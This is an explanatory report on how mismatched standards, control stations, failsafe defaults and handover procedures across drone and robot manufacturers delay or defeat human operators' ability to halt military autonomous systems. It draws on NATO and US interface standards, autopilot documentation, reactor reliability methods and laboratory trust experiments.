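# Human Oversight of Military Autonomous Systems from Different Manufacturers

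## What oversight asks of an operator, and how systems can fail to fit together

Armed forces use drones, robot boats and ground robots for reconnaissance, supply and attack, and they buy them from many companies. Human oversight is a person's ability to see what a machine is doing, understand it, and change or stop it in time. That ability depends mostly on the product's design and the operator's skill when the equipment comes from one maker, but when it comes from several, it also depends on whether the products work together, which no single company can guarantee.

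One operator might have three drones in the air, each from a different company and with its own control station. One is searching a tree line, another is relaying radio traffic, and the third is watching a road. If the drone over the road starts to drift towards a village that the mission plan puts off limits, the operator has to notice the drift on one of three screens, work out that it isn't part of the plan, pick up that drone's control station, remember what the halt command is called in that maker's software, and send it. Each step is easy on its own, but the drone keeps flying while the operator works through them.

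An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or it acts by itself. An autonomous system is an uncrewed system that selects some of its own actions without continuous human steering. If the drone in the example above is autonomous, its drift may be a detour that its software selected, so the operator has one more possibility to rule out. A control station is the hardware and software an operator uses to command an uncrewed system, and can be anything from a tablet to a truck full of screens. Zuppello (2023), writing for Finabel, a European centre for army interoperability, reports that in practice each uncrewed system connects to its own dedicated station by its own protocol, so only one operator can command it. That description rests on a 2009 conference paper, but it probably still fits the experience of drone crews in Ukraine, who often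 carry several control stations.

Interoperability is the ability of separately made systems, and the people using them, to exchange information and commands and act on them correctly. The US Defense Department's definition, which Zuppello dates to 1967, likewise covers units and forces as well as systems. It requires them to use what they exchange to operate effectively together, so a working data link is not enough.

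### Four layers of mismatch

Two products can fail to work together at the physical or radio link, in the format of their messages, in the meaning of those messages, or in the procedures and training of the unit that uses them.

The communication link is the clearest example of how systems can fail to fit together. Some drones are now controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them, and they emit no radio signal. By early 2026, these drones made up 30% to 50% of the drones in some frontline Ukrainian units, according to industry reporting cited by Idan in *The next drone threat won't look like the last*. A control station that has only a radio cannot communicate with them, whatever software it runs.

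Even when two systems are connected, one may not be able to read the other's messages. MAVLink, a message standard for drones, has two versions, and ArduPilot's *mavlink basics* gives their maximum message lengths as 263 and 280 bytes. A receiver designed only for the older version cannot be relied on to read the newer one. Companies may also add their own messages. *MAVLink Customisation*, part of the developer guide for the widely used control-station program QGroundControl, says programmers must add the definitions of any new messages before the program can support them.

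A subtler problem is that the same message can mean different things to different systems. Autopilot programs, for example, use different numbers for their flight modes, which are operating states such as "hold position" or "return home". According to MAVLink's *Standard Modes Protocol*, a control station could not be sure what another autopilot's numbers meant unless the station's developers already knew that autopilot. A newer part of the standard defines a common set of modes. The autopilot software PX4 supports it from version 1.15. ArduPilot, another autopilot program, sends a list of mode names as of version 4.8 but does not mark which ones are standard, so the station can show the operator little beyond the name. Some modes also behave differently on different vehicles, according to PX4's *Flight Modes (Developers)*. "Hold" makes a multirotor hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to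 circle because it cannot stop in the air, and over the road in the example that circle might take it across the village.

Procedures and training can fail even when every message arrives and is interpreted correctly. Suppose a unit learned its emergency drill on drones that fly home when the operator flips a certain switch, and then receives a model on which the switch in the same place cuts the motors. An operator following the old drill could cut the motors while trying to bring the drone home, even though the equipment has no defect.

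These layers roughly follow the lower levels of a model for military simulation software that Tolk, Diallo and Turnitsa describe in *Applying the Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model*: technical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic interoperability. Two higher levels cover changes over time and the assumptions behind each model. The pragmatic level concerns whether systems take account of each other's methods and procedures. In a mixed fleet, people memorize many of those procedures or keep them on laminated cards, so the fourth layer here includes the unit. Tolk and colleagues also thought that standards already handled data exchange well enough, and that aligning concepts was the hard part. That seems half right for drones. A technician will usually find a dead link or an unreadable message during setup, because the screen stays blank. A mismatch of meaning or habit can go unnoticed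 through months of routine flying if nobody needs the command it affects.

### From noticing to effect

To stop a machine, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose the right command, and have that command take effect. Reactor crews face a similar problem, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done a good deal of research on how they fail at it. NRC's 2016 *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* divides the work into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. A later handbook, NRC's 2022 *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, treats these steps as conditional, so analysts assess whether a crew would understand a problem assuming it has already detected it. Even an excellent stop button therefore doesn't help an operator who misses the problem while looking at another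 screen.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy, law and psychology to reach largely the same conclusion in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including the state of the system and what each possible intervention would do. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

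Noticing, understanding and choosing all fall under epistemic access, and having the command take effect falls under causal power. Mismatched equipment mostly undermines these two conditions. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. In a mixed fleet, a stop button can be a pseudo-option even when both the button and the drone work, because the drone has no programmed response to the message the button sends. Official rules that call for interfaces a trained operator can understand address epistemic access but largely neglect this problem of causal power.

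Self-control and good intentions have no counterpart among the four steps, and an operator who has not slept for two days lacks self-control with any equipment. Mismatched systems still affect both indirectly, because monitoring three sets of alarms is tiring, and Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to knowledge, self-control and intentions. They also point out that supervising a fleet can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concludes that overseers need a stimulating task and some autonomy in how they do it.

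According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If so, an operator who could not have found the right station in time was not responsible for what the drone did, even if the duty roster put that operator in charge. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of literature on drone swarms mainly in disaster response, describes the same gap from the organisation's perspective. Operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt, and blame then tends to fall on whoever sat nearest the machine. A little experimental evidence supports the link between choice and responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice.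 This finding does not measure what they could have done to prevent the crash.

### A time budget

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as one of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. They note that a few seconds' warning may be too short to understand a problem, and that an option open for a split second may be no option at all. For a moving vehicle, time deserves a more central place, and a simple inequality provides one:

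time to notice + time to understand + time to find the right control station + time to issue the command + time for the command to arrive and take effect < time before harm

Reactor analysts use the same comparison. NRC staff calculate the latest time an operator could act and still keep a plant within its safety criteria, then subtract the time the action needs to get the margin. They count the time spent walking to the equipment and fetching tools, which for a drone operator would include reaching for another tablet. They also count the time until the action achieves its result, so for a drone the count should include the time it takes to brake.

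The numbers in this example are invented. The drone is 300 metres from the village and flies at 15 metres per second, so it would arrive in 20 seconds. With one station and one set of commands for all three drones, the operator needs 14 seconds. With three stations, the operator looks at each screen for three seconds in turn, so each goes unwatched for six seconds out of nine. If a drone starts to drift at a random moment, the operator looks at its screen two seconds later on average, and six at worst. Unfamiliar mode names and menus add more seconds. The middle column shows a halfway case, in which the drones share a screen but each maker's drone keeps its own modes and commands.

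| Seconds (invented) | One station, common commands | One station, each maker's own commands | Three stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Understand | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Find the right station | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Issue the command | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Arrive and take effect | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| Left over from 20 | 6 | 2 | −3 |

With three stations, the command comes three seconds late. Moving everything to one screen saves five of the nine seconds lost in this example. The other four remain because they come from differences in meaning.

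Two spare seconds may not be enough, because people vary in how long they take. In the data that NRC staff draw on, most crews finish a task near some typical time and a few take far longer, so the staff recommend describing the times with a skewed curve, the lognormal distribution. In one of their illustrations, half the crews finish within 30 minutes and 95% within 40. If the invented totals are medians with the same proportional spread, and the deadline stays at 20 seconds, the operator is too late about 2% of the time with a total of 14 seconds, 27% with 18, and 79% with 23. NRC warns that using a fixed deadline leads analysts to underestimate the risk. That applies to the 14- and 18-second cases, since wind and speed would make the real deadline vary too.

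Being slow is also only one way to fail. NRC's method combines the chance of running out of time, Pt, with the chance of making a mistake even when there is time, Pc:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

If the operator in the middle case also sends a wrong command one time in ten, the overall chance of failure rises from 27% to just over a third. Mismatched equipment can increase both probabilities, because the operator has to hunt for the right menu and may then halt the wrong drone. Some mistakes allow a second attempt if the operator notices the error early enough, but the example leaves no time for one.

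The budget leaves out whether stopping was the right decision and covers only one emergency at a time. It also treats the deadline as fixed, although commanders can often lengthen it by flying slower or drawing the forbidden zone wider. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) examines what happens when several vehicles need attention at once. A vehicle in trouble may wait because the operator has not noticed, is busy with another vehicle, or is still solving its problem. Failure to notice can alone add seconds to minutes of delay. Counting these waits in a simulated mission reduced the estimate of how many drones one person could manage by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the largest source of delay. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. The four simulated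 drones were identical, so these reductions came from the number of vehicles alone, and any reduction from mixing manufacturers would be additional.

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

The claim that mixed equipment weakens oversight involves four steps: the products differ at some layer, the difference delays an operator by seconds or causes a mistake, the command therefore goes out late or wrong, and harm follows. Different kinds of evidence apply to different steps, so each step needs to be examined separately.

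Message standards and product manuals show whether two products can exchange a stop command, but not how long a tired sergeant takes to find it. Experiments can measure that delay and isolate its cause, though often with simulated vehicles and no danger. Field trials use real equipment, at a place and time the organisers choose. Accident investigators can sometimes trace the whole chain from a misread display to a wreck, but they don't see the many flights on which the same mismatch did no damage, so their reports can't show how often it causes an accident. Accounts from Ukraine come from crews at war, who seldom have time to record why a drone was lost. Procurement records help explain why mismatched equipment keeps arriving, and official rules set out what somebody is supposed to check, but neither includes reaction times.

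For their 2016 study, NRC researchers pooled evidence from thousands of papers from laboratories, crew simulations and the field, and inferred which conditions lead to which kinds of error. They had an advantage because reactor crews are much alike. The crews are highly trained, supervised, and work from written procedures. Operators of mixed fleets have much less in common, so a result from one group is a weaker guide to the next. Pooling too early would also make it easier to mistake a firm result about one part of the oversight process for a result about the whole. For example, someone might cite a demonstration that a stop command reaches the drone as evidence that an operator would have sent it in time.

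## What interface standards specify and what they leave to manufacturers

An interface standard is a published agreement on how separately made equipment connects. If a drone and a control station follow the same standard, an operator may be able to fly the drone from that station, but the standard does not guarantee it. The standards that armed forces use define most of the messages that pass between the two, but they specify much less about what the aircraft must do when a message arrives or what the operator sees. Where a standard leaves a choice open, two manufacturers can choose differently and both comply.

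### The structure of STANAG 4586

STANAG 4586 is a NATO standardization agreement on control systems for uncrewed aircraft. *Interoperability of armed forces unmanned systems* reports that European armed forces widely accept it. The paper is by Müller, Segor and colleagues, who worked on INTERACT, a European Commission project to make unmanned systems work together.

The agreement has had several editions, and a product can comply with one and not another. In the third edition, which NATO circulated as a draft for ratification, most messages have an old number and a new one. The command that terminates a flight changed from 46 to 2005. A station that sends the old number cannot terminate the flight of an aircraft built for the new one unless something translates between them. NATO (2017) then replaced the third edition but kept its five levels of interoperability. One standards catalogue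 lists the message volume of that replacement, NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), as superseded in 2021. A contract that asks for "STANAG 4586" without naming an edition is therefore ambiguous. The message numbers below come from the third-edition draft, and later editions may differ in detail.

An operator's command passes through two main components. The operator works at the core control system, which is meant to be the same for every aircraft and converts each action into a standard message. A vehicle-specific module, usually supplied by the aircraft's manufacturer, translates that message into the aircraft's own commands and translates the aircraft's reports back into standard messages. The module can sit on the ground, in the aircraft, or partly in each. An aircraft that uses the standard messages directly, over a compatible radio link,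 does not need a module on the ground.

The manufacturer's module lets an older aircraft join the scheme without a redesign, but it also determines what a standard command does in practice. NATO warns that when a new type of aircraft joins a fleet, each existing control station may need a new module, which somebody has to integrate and validate. A force with four kinds of station and five kinds of aircraft could have 20 pairings to check.

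The agreement describes what a station can do with an aircraft by five levels:

| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

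In the third edition, the levels are independent, so a higher level does not automatically include the lower ones. A station with only level 4 can steer a drone but cannot point its camera. The levels also depend on the payload. Two aircraft can both qualify for level 2, one with an infrared camera and the other with a radar, and a station that can display the camera's images may be unable to display the radar's data.

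Level 5 has no standard messages. The general mode command includes a few basic options such as "launch" and "autoland", but anything more elaborate requires the manufacturer's own messages or screens. A common controller, a single control station meant to command systems from several manufacturers, therefore needs the help of an aircraft's manufacturer to offer full control of that aircraft.

### What happens when the operator presses "hold"

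Suppose the drone that was drifting towards the village and its station both comply with STANAG 4586. When the operator presses "hold", the station sends message 2001, the mode command, with the value 12, meaning "loiter".

Message 2004 specifies the pattern the aircraft should fly, which can be a circle, a racetrack, a figure of eight, a hover, or a pattern defined by the manufacturer. The direction of turn can be clockwise, counter-clockwise, into the wind or "vehicle dependent". The centre of the pattern should come from message 2002. However, if the course setting in message 2003 is on "configuration", a table in the draft marks the source of the centre as "not defined" and leaves the module to supply the missing function. Two compliant aircraft could therefore respond to the same button by circling different points. NATO says the modes are a common way to express what an aircraft should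 do, and that the implementation is up to the manufacturer.

One setting in Message 2003 can also mislead operators. It applies the operator's chosen height only until the aircraft reaches the next waypoint, then returns the aircraft to the height in the mission plan. An operator who raised the drone to clear a power line and overlooked this setting would see it descend again at the next waypoint, even though the system had no fault. This would be mode confusion, in which an operator is mistaken about which operating state an automated system is in.

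If holding fails, the operator can terminate the flight with message 2005. To prevent accidental termination, the station must send the message once to arm the function and again to execute it. But the standard defines only one value for the type of termination, "not specified", and leaves all other values to the manufacturer. One aircraft might open a parachute and another cut its engine, so the risk to people on the ground would differ considerably.

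The standard limits only part of the time these commands take. The station must send a mode command within one second of the operator's input and a termination command within half a second. The standard sets no maximum for the exchange between the core system and the module, and the radio link and the aircraft add their own delays. Manufacturers can route urgent manual controls directly through the module to avoid some of this delay. The network method used for the messages does not guarantee delivery, so a station can request an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement confirms only receipt, so the operator has to check the aircraft's next status report to find out whether it has changed mode.

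### Optional fields, private messages and borrowed screens

Every standard message begins with a set of bits that mark which of its fields are present. When a station connects, the module can report that it does not support certain fields or a whole message. This flexibility is sensible, since an aircraft that cannot hover should not have to accept a hover command. It also means the same station can offer a control for one aircraft but not another.

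Manufacturers can define private messages, numbered 50000 to 65000, for functions that the standard messages do not cover. Some manufacturers prefer to keep such interfaces closed, partly for commercial reasons.

The agreement sets looser requirements for the operator display. NATO lists what a station must let a qualified operator do, but does not prescribe the number of screens, the switches or the format of the data, so compliant stations can look different. For information specific to one aircraft, the module sends the station a ready-made window, much as a website sends a page to a browser. The station can show that window but cannot interpret or alter its contents.

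NATO gives the example of an engine fault. A standard warning light flashes, the operator clicks on it, the station requests the details, and a window opens with the manufacturer's own engine display. That display may look different for every aircraft in the fleet. The arrangement is reasonable because a station that stored displays for dozens of aircraft would be hard to keep up to date. However, an operator dealing with a fault under pressure is likely to have to rely on the display they know least.

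The agreement defines three alert levels. A warning requires immediate action, a caution requires immediate awareness, and an advisory can wait. The agreement treats general health warnings as common to all aircraft and detailed health monitoring as specific to each.

Link-loss behaviour, meaning what an aircraft does when it loses contact with its operator, is also specific to each aircraft. Under the agreement, the crew is expected to select a recovery plan before take-off, which may include a pre-programmed route home. The agreement does not set a default plan for all aircraft, and it notes that plans differ in how much priority they give to the emergency over the mission. This is a serious gap for oversight, because an operator who is wrong about what the aircraft will do cannot intervene once the link is lost.

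These gaps are deliberate. NATO says that compliance with the agreement "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". The agreement excludes operators' proficiency and the concept of operations, which is a commander's plan for how to use the equipment. It therefore does not cover the fourth layer of mismatch, procedures and training.

### Profiles for the US Army and for ground robots

A profile can reduce this freedom. It is a document that selects among a standard's options and specifies some of the details the standard leaves open. The U.S. Army (2026) maintains two sets of interoperability profiles for its uncrewed aircraft, both based on STANAG 4586. Block I covers the fleet's capabilities from about 2006 to 2024. Block III adds newer radio links, satellite communication, and behaviours for aircraft that work in teams. The working group that maintains the profiles has more than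 650 participants from over 100 organisations.

The Army permits private messages and documents them alongside these profiles, so that a second company can implement a message that would otherwise be proprietary to the first. This should make a mixed American fleet considerably easier to operate than one that relies on the NATO text alone. Allies may not benefit, because the specifications are export-controlled and the Army supplies them only to eligible recipients. An allied station could comply with STANAG 4586 and still be unable to use an American aircraft's private messages.

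The U.S. Army also gives suppliers software to test commands and sensor data before they deliver their products. The tools for testing radio links involve firmware, and the Army does not distribute them, so suppliers that pass every available self-test must still arrange a separate check that the radios connect.

Ground robots have a separate international standard, the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), which defines messages and protocols for communication within a robot and between the robot and its control station. Müller and colleagues found it comprehensive but shaped by the needs of ground vehicles. It has detailed commands for robot arms and grippers but lacks some more abstract ones, such as an instruction to point a payload at a given location. An operator used to commanding a drone's camera to point at a crossroads might have to aim a ground robot's camera manually.

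The US military's profile for ground robots specifies how to use the JAUS messages and adds others. These additions are labelled "custom" but are published to the profile's community of users, with the aim of getting them into JAUS itself. The profile also goes beyond messages to cover plugs, mounts and requirements for the operator's interface. A test tool checks whether a component sends the required messages and goes through the right sequence of states, but it does not measure how far a robot travels after a stop command.

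No finished standard joins the two traditions. NATO began work on STANAG 4817, for a control station covering several domains, but Müller and colleagues report that development stopped during their own project. They chose to extend STANAG 4586 instead, and proposed adding payloads such as sonar and laser scanners. STANAG 4586 currently covers the control of single aircraft and their payloads. A unit with a drone, a robot boat and a ground robot has to combine standards that were not designed to work together.

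### Mission messages and MAVLink

The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) operates at a higher level. It provides messages that machines use to coordinate missions, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's web page *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*. A mission program might use these messages to assign a search to an aircraft, whose own software would then work out how to fly the search.

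Open Arsenal's documentation page, *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*, lists the standard's common message definitions, interaction patterns, and compliance rules. Programs may adopt only the messages they need and choose how to encode and transmit them. Two programs could therefore both use UCI correctly but be unable to exchange an order, because one omitted the message or they encoded it differently. The page does not list display design among the standard's components. An operator who assigns tasks through such a system still needs another way to see why an aircraft has departed from its task, and perhaps to take direct control.

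MAVLink is a small, open drone standard that is common on inexpensive aircraft. It defines a regular "heartbeat" message that identifies the type of autopilot and its current mode, as well as how a control station sends a command and how the aircraft accepts or refuses it. For alarms, it provides a severity scale and a short text field, but the autopilot's developers write the text and decide what triggers an alarm. A station can also read and change an aircraft's settings through standard messages, but the settings and their names differ between autopilots. These settings include what the aircraft does when it loses its link to the station.

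### Two autopilots that share a standard

PX4 and ArduPilot both use MAVLink, and an operator can fly aircraft running either autopilot from the same control-station program. Suppose a unit has two small multirotors that look much alike, one running PX4 and the other ArduPilot. Each has a handheld controller with sticks and a separate data link to a control station. The values below are the two projects' documented defaults for multirotors, with the name of the governing setting in brackets where there is one.

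| Event | PX4 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the autopilot treats the handheld controller as lost | 0.5 seconds (COM_RC_LOSS_T) | 1 second (RC_FS_TIMEOUT) |
| Pause before it acts | 5 seconds in Hold (COM_FAIL_ACT_T) | None |
| Action | Return (NAV_RCL_ACT = 2) | Return (FS_THR_ENABLE = 1) |
| Minimum height for the return flight | 60 metres | 15 metres |
| Operator moves the sticks during the return, after the link recovers | Operator regains control (COM_RC_OVERRIDE = 1) | Return continues until the operator changes mode |
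| Time until the autopilot treats the control station as lost | 10 seconds (COM_DL_LOSS_T) | 5 seconds (FS_GCS_TIMEOUT) |
| Action | None (NAV_DLL_ACT = 0) | None (FS_GCS_ENABLE = 0) |

These defaults can change between releases. PX4's setup files for particular airframes can override the default return height, and companies that build drones on either autopilot often choose their own values.

The ArduPilot and PX4 drones both return home when the handheld controller loses contact, but they differ in how long they wait and how high they climb. Suppose both are flying at 10 metres, with a wood of 20-metre trees between them and home, when a jammer cuts off both controllers at once. After one second, the ArduPilot drone climbs to 15 metres and flies into the trees on its way home. The PX4 drone hovers for about five seconds, then climbs well above the trees before heading home. An operator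 who learned on PX4 would wrongly expect the ArduPilot drone to allow a few seconds to restore the link and then fly safely over the wood.

If the link comes back before the drone reaches the trees, the operator will probably push the sticks to turn it away. This works with PX4, but the ArduPilot drone continues its return until somebody selects another mode. With the link restored and the drone not responding to the sticks, the operator could easily spend several seconds suspecting the radio.

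If only the control-station link fails, neither drone changes its behavior by default, so a drone on a programmed mission continues it. An operator who has seen both drones return after losing the handheld controller's signal may mistakenly expect them to return in this case too. If a manufacturer has switched on the return function in only one of the drones, that one would come back, and the operator might wait in vain for the other.

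The mode names are also misleading. An operator who is used to hovering in PX4's Hold and looks for the same word on the ArduPilot drone will find Altitude Hold, which keeps the height but leaves horizontal movement to the pilot. With the sticks centred, the drone levels off but coasts on, and the wind can carry it further, when the operator wanted it to hover over the road near the village. ArduPilot's nearest equivalents are Loiter, which holds position but lets the pilot move the drone with the sticks, and Brake, which stops the drone and ignores the sticks. In PX4's Hold, moving the sticks gives the operator control again by default, so an operator who stops the ArduPilot drone with Brake may not know how to move it again.

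The mismatched mode numbers could cause a more serious error. Mode 5 is Loiter in ArduPilot's multirotor software, but main mode 5 in PX4 is Acro, a manual mode for aerobatics in which the aircraft does not level itself. A station that sent ArduPilot's number to the PX4 drone would request Acro when the operator wanted to hold position. Competent station software avoids this error by checking the autopilot type in the heartbeat message. The confusion over Altitude Hold is harder to prevent in software, because the station displays the correct name and sends the command that the operator selected.

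A unit could remove most of these differences in an afternoon by setting the same return height and the same response to each kind of link loss on both drones, provided someone knows about the differences and has permission to change the settings. The operators' checklist would still need to mention the five-second pause and the response to the sticks.

### A handover, message by message

Handover is the transfer of control of a vehicle from one operator or control station to another. Under STANAG 4586, it consists mostly of two messages. A station sends message 1 to request or give up control, and the module replies with message 2.

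1. B broadcasts message 1 to discover which aircraft are available. The module responds with message 2, once for each aircraft and payload it can offer. This reply has separate fields for the access that B is authorised to have and the access that the module has granted. If B's display blurs that distinction, B's operator may believe that control has already passed.

2. B sends message 1 again to request control of the drone at level 4. The module refuses as long as A is in control, unless B marks the request as an override.

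3. A sends message 1 with the value for "relinquish". A's operator may now consider the job done and turn to something else. If B's next request is late, or the network loses it, neither station is in control.

4. B repeats its request, and the module grants it in message 2. If that reply fails to reach B, the module treats B as the controller while B's screen still shows a pending request. Other stations can follow these exchanges because the replies go out over a shared network. The standard permits them to do so but does not require it, so A may have no reliable indication that B has taken over.

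5. The drone may have only one directional antenna, which has to turn from A's ground terminal to B's. Message 34000 coordinates this step, and a field in message 1 indicates whether to wait for it. Until the antenna turns, B can have authority over the drone without a radio path to it. Message 35000 reports the status of the handover, but the module sends it only in response to a request.

6. B now controls the aircraft, and A may still control the camera. A keeps it until A gives it up, loses the connection, or B specifically requests it. Both screens could correctly show "in control", each referring to a different part of the same drone.

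An override shortens this sequence, and in an emergency it may be the only way to stop a drone whose operator is not responding. It also creates the clearest opportunity for disagreement over who has control. A loses control without doing anything, and if its software misses the module's reply, A's operator may keep sending commands that the module rejects. If A is also asserting an override, however, B's override does not displace it, and B's operator would need to telephone A's operator or find them in person.

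Handover also takes time. The standard allows up to two seconds for the request and two for the reply, though a good network should be much faster. In the invented example of the drone 20 seconds from the village, the operator with a shared screen had only two seconds to spare. If that operator first had to obtain control from another station, a handover at the permitted limits would take four seconds, twice that margin.

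Even when both stations show the same operator in control, their settings for the drone may differ. NATO lists managing handover data among the vehicle-specific functions, so the standard does not guarantee that B's controls will match A's at transfer. The positions of physical levers can also differ, as they did in 2006 when a US Predator B crashed after its pilot switched to a second console.

Newer designs address some of these problems. The U.S. Army describes the Block III process, which allows interactions with several aircraft at once, as more robust. Müller and colleagues say a control station should display the owner and current controller of each vehicle and payload. That would help A's operator notice an override if the display also showed when it last received an update.

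In their ordinary setup, PX4 and ArduPilot, which use MAVLink, accept most commands from any station on their network. If two operators send conflicting commands to one drone, the latest accepted command takes effect. Neither operator has formally lost control, so there may be no handover message to warn them.

### Possible failures and their frequency

Engineers can find failures before anybody flies by reading the documentation. An engineer with the two autopilots' manuals could find the difference in return heights in a few minutes, while organisers of a field trial would find it only if they happened to break the link near tall trees. But an engineer can't tell from the manuals how often the difference leads to a crash. Estimating that would require counting link losses as well as crashes, because three crashes in 30 link losses is a much higher rate than three in 30,000.

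Readers who rely on the documents alone can also overestimate or underestimate the risk of failure. If an integrator has harmonised every setting, trained the crews and tested each pairing, most of the possible failures will never occur. But software does not always behave as documented, and two products with compatible specifications may fail together because of a programming error. Local conditions matter at least as much as the documents. A return height of 15 metres may never cause an accident over open steppe, but with the same setting, a unit based behind a wood could lose a drone nearly every time a jammer is switched on.

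## Laboratory experiments on operators who supervise several systems

A laboratory experiment can measure how much a mismatch between systems delays an operator, which nobody can tell from a manual. The experimenter can give every participant the same emergency and change one feature of the equipment at a time.

Psychologists have used laboratory experiments to study trust, particularly whether one unreliable machine makes people distrust the reliable ones beside it. Other researchers have measured operators' workload and how well they know what their vehicles are doing. In the experiments below, researchers varied the number of machines, their reliability, and how they looked or sounded. None compared control stations from different manufacturers, so the results apply only indirectly to mixed fleets.

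### One unreliable aid among several

An operator with several drones can't watch the raw data from all of them, so they depend on automated aids, such as an alarm that sounds when a drone leaves its route or software that labels a vehicle as friendly or hostile. System-wide trust is the tendency to trust several aids equally, so that an unreliable aid lowers trust in reliable ones. With component-specific trust, the operator instead judges each aid by its own record.

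In an experiment by Keller and Rice, participants tended to treat a perfectly reliable aid and an unreliable one as a single unit. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) built on this work in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, asking participants to monitor four gauges using aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Feedback and information about the aids improved overall performance, but participants' agreement with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report to the US Air Force, writes that Rice and Geels had tried similar remedies and that system-wide trust had remained dominant there too.

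Researchers measure trust by behaviour as well as by questionnaire. Compliance is acting when an aid warns, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* expresses both as percentages:

compliance = warnings the operator accepts ÷ all warnings

reliance = silences the operator accepts ÷ all silences

Suppose an operator supervises two drones from different manufacturers, each with an alarm that should sound when the drone drifts off its route. Each drone drifts in 20 of 100 checks. Drone B's alarm is always right. Drone A's alarm sounds for all 20 drifts but also in 30 of the other 80 checks, so it is right in 70 of the 100 checks, or 70% reliable. Accepting a warning means acting on it without looking at the camera first.

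| Per 100 checks (invented) | Drone A's alarm | Drone B's alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 50 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 20 | 20 |
| Warnings the operator accepts | 25 | 14 |
| Compliance | 50% | 70% |
| Silences | 50 | 80 |
| Correct silences | 50 | 80 |
| Silences the operator accepts | 40 | 68 |
| Reliance | 80% | 85% |

Most of A's warnings are false, so the operator has good reason to doubt them, but mistakenly carries some of that doubt over to B. The operator checks the camera before acting on six of B's 20 warnings, all of which are real. In the earlier example of the drone 20 seconds from a village, an operator with one station and common commands had six seconds to spare. An eight-second camera check would make the stop command take effect two seconds late, even though the alarm, the station and the drone all worked properly. The operator also looks at B's camera during 12 of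 the 80 times B is silent. At five seconds a look, that takes a minute of attention away from A, the drone that needs it.

False alarms from one aid seem to reduce operators' trust in other aids more than misses do. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) asked participants to watch for failures on eight gauges, each with its own aid. The first aid was 70% reliable and made either false alarms or misses, while the other seven were always right. Both kinds of error made participants depend less on the seven good aids, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did.

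This is a problem for a mixed fleet because each company sets its own alarms. A company may reasonably accept more false alarms on its own drone to avoid missing a failure. But if the gauge results also apply to mixed fleets, those false alarms will make operators respond more slowly to another company's alarms, and neither company would see the problem in its own tests.

The bad aids in these experiments were very unreliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* estimates that an aid may be worse than no aid when its reliability is below roughly 70–75%. A drone alarm that is right 95% of the time might spread much less distrust.

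Generalising from one machine to another is also sometimes justified. Two drones that run the same autopilot may share a fault, so an operator who sees one fail has some reason to doubt the other. In the experiments that doubt was always misplaced, because the researchers had made the other aids perfect. Drones from different companies probably share fewer faults, although they may still use the same autopilot or depend on the same satellite signals. System-wide trust should therefore mislead operators more often in a mixed fleet than in a uniform one.

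### Whether people tell the drones apart

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, studied the same question with four simulated drones instead of gauges. Software on each drone identified targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received information about performance, they were less accurate, checked the software's answers more often, and spent longer checking. They also rated the other drones less trustworthy, even though those drones were always right.

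Shaw describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The drones flew to their targets without help, and each of the 161 students could either accept the software's label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. In some groups all four drones were always right, and in others the first drone was right only 70% of the time. Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer. Students who had the bad drone but no such information trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Those with the information rated the bad drone as less trustworthy than the good ones, but were only slightly more accurate overall.

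The two accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible. Information can lead people to rate the good drones above the bad one, even if they still rate the good drones lower than they would in a fleet with no bad drone. For oversight, the small gain in accuracy is the more worrying result. A commander who tells a unit which drone is unreliable may correct the operators' beliefs without changing their behavior much.

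Making the drones look different did not prevent system-wide trust either. Kluck and colleagues gave half their participants four similar drones and the other half drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Both groups showed it, according to Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still regarded each aircraft as just another drone.

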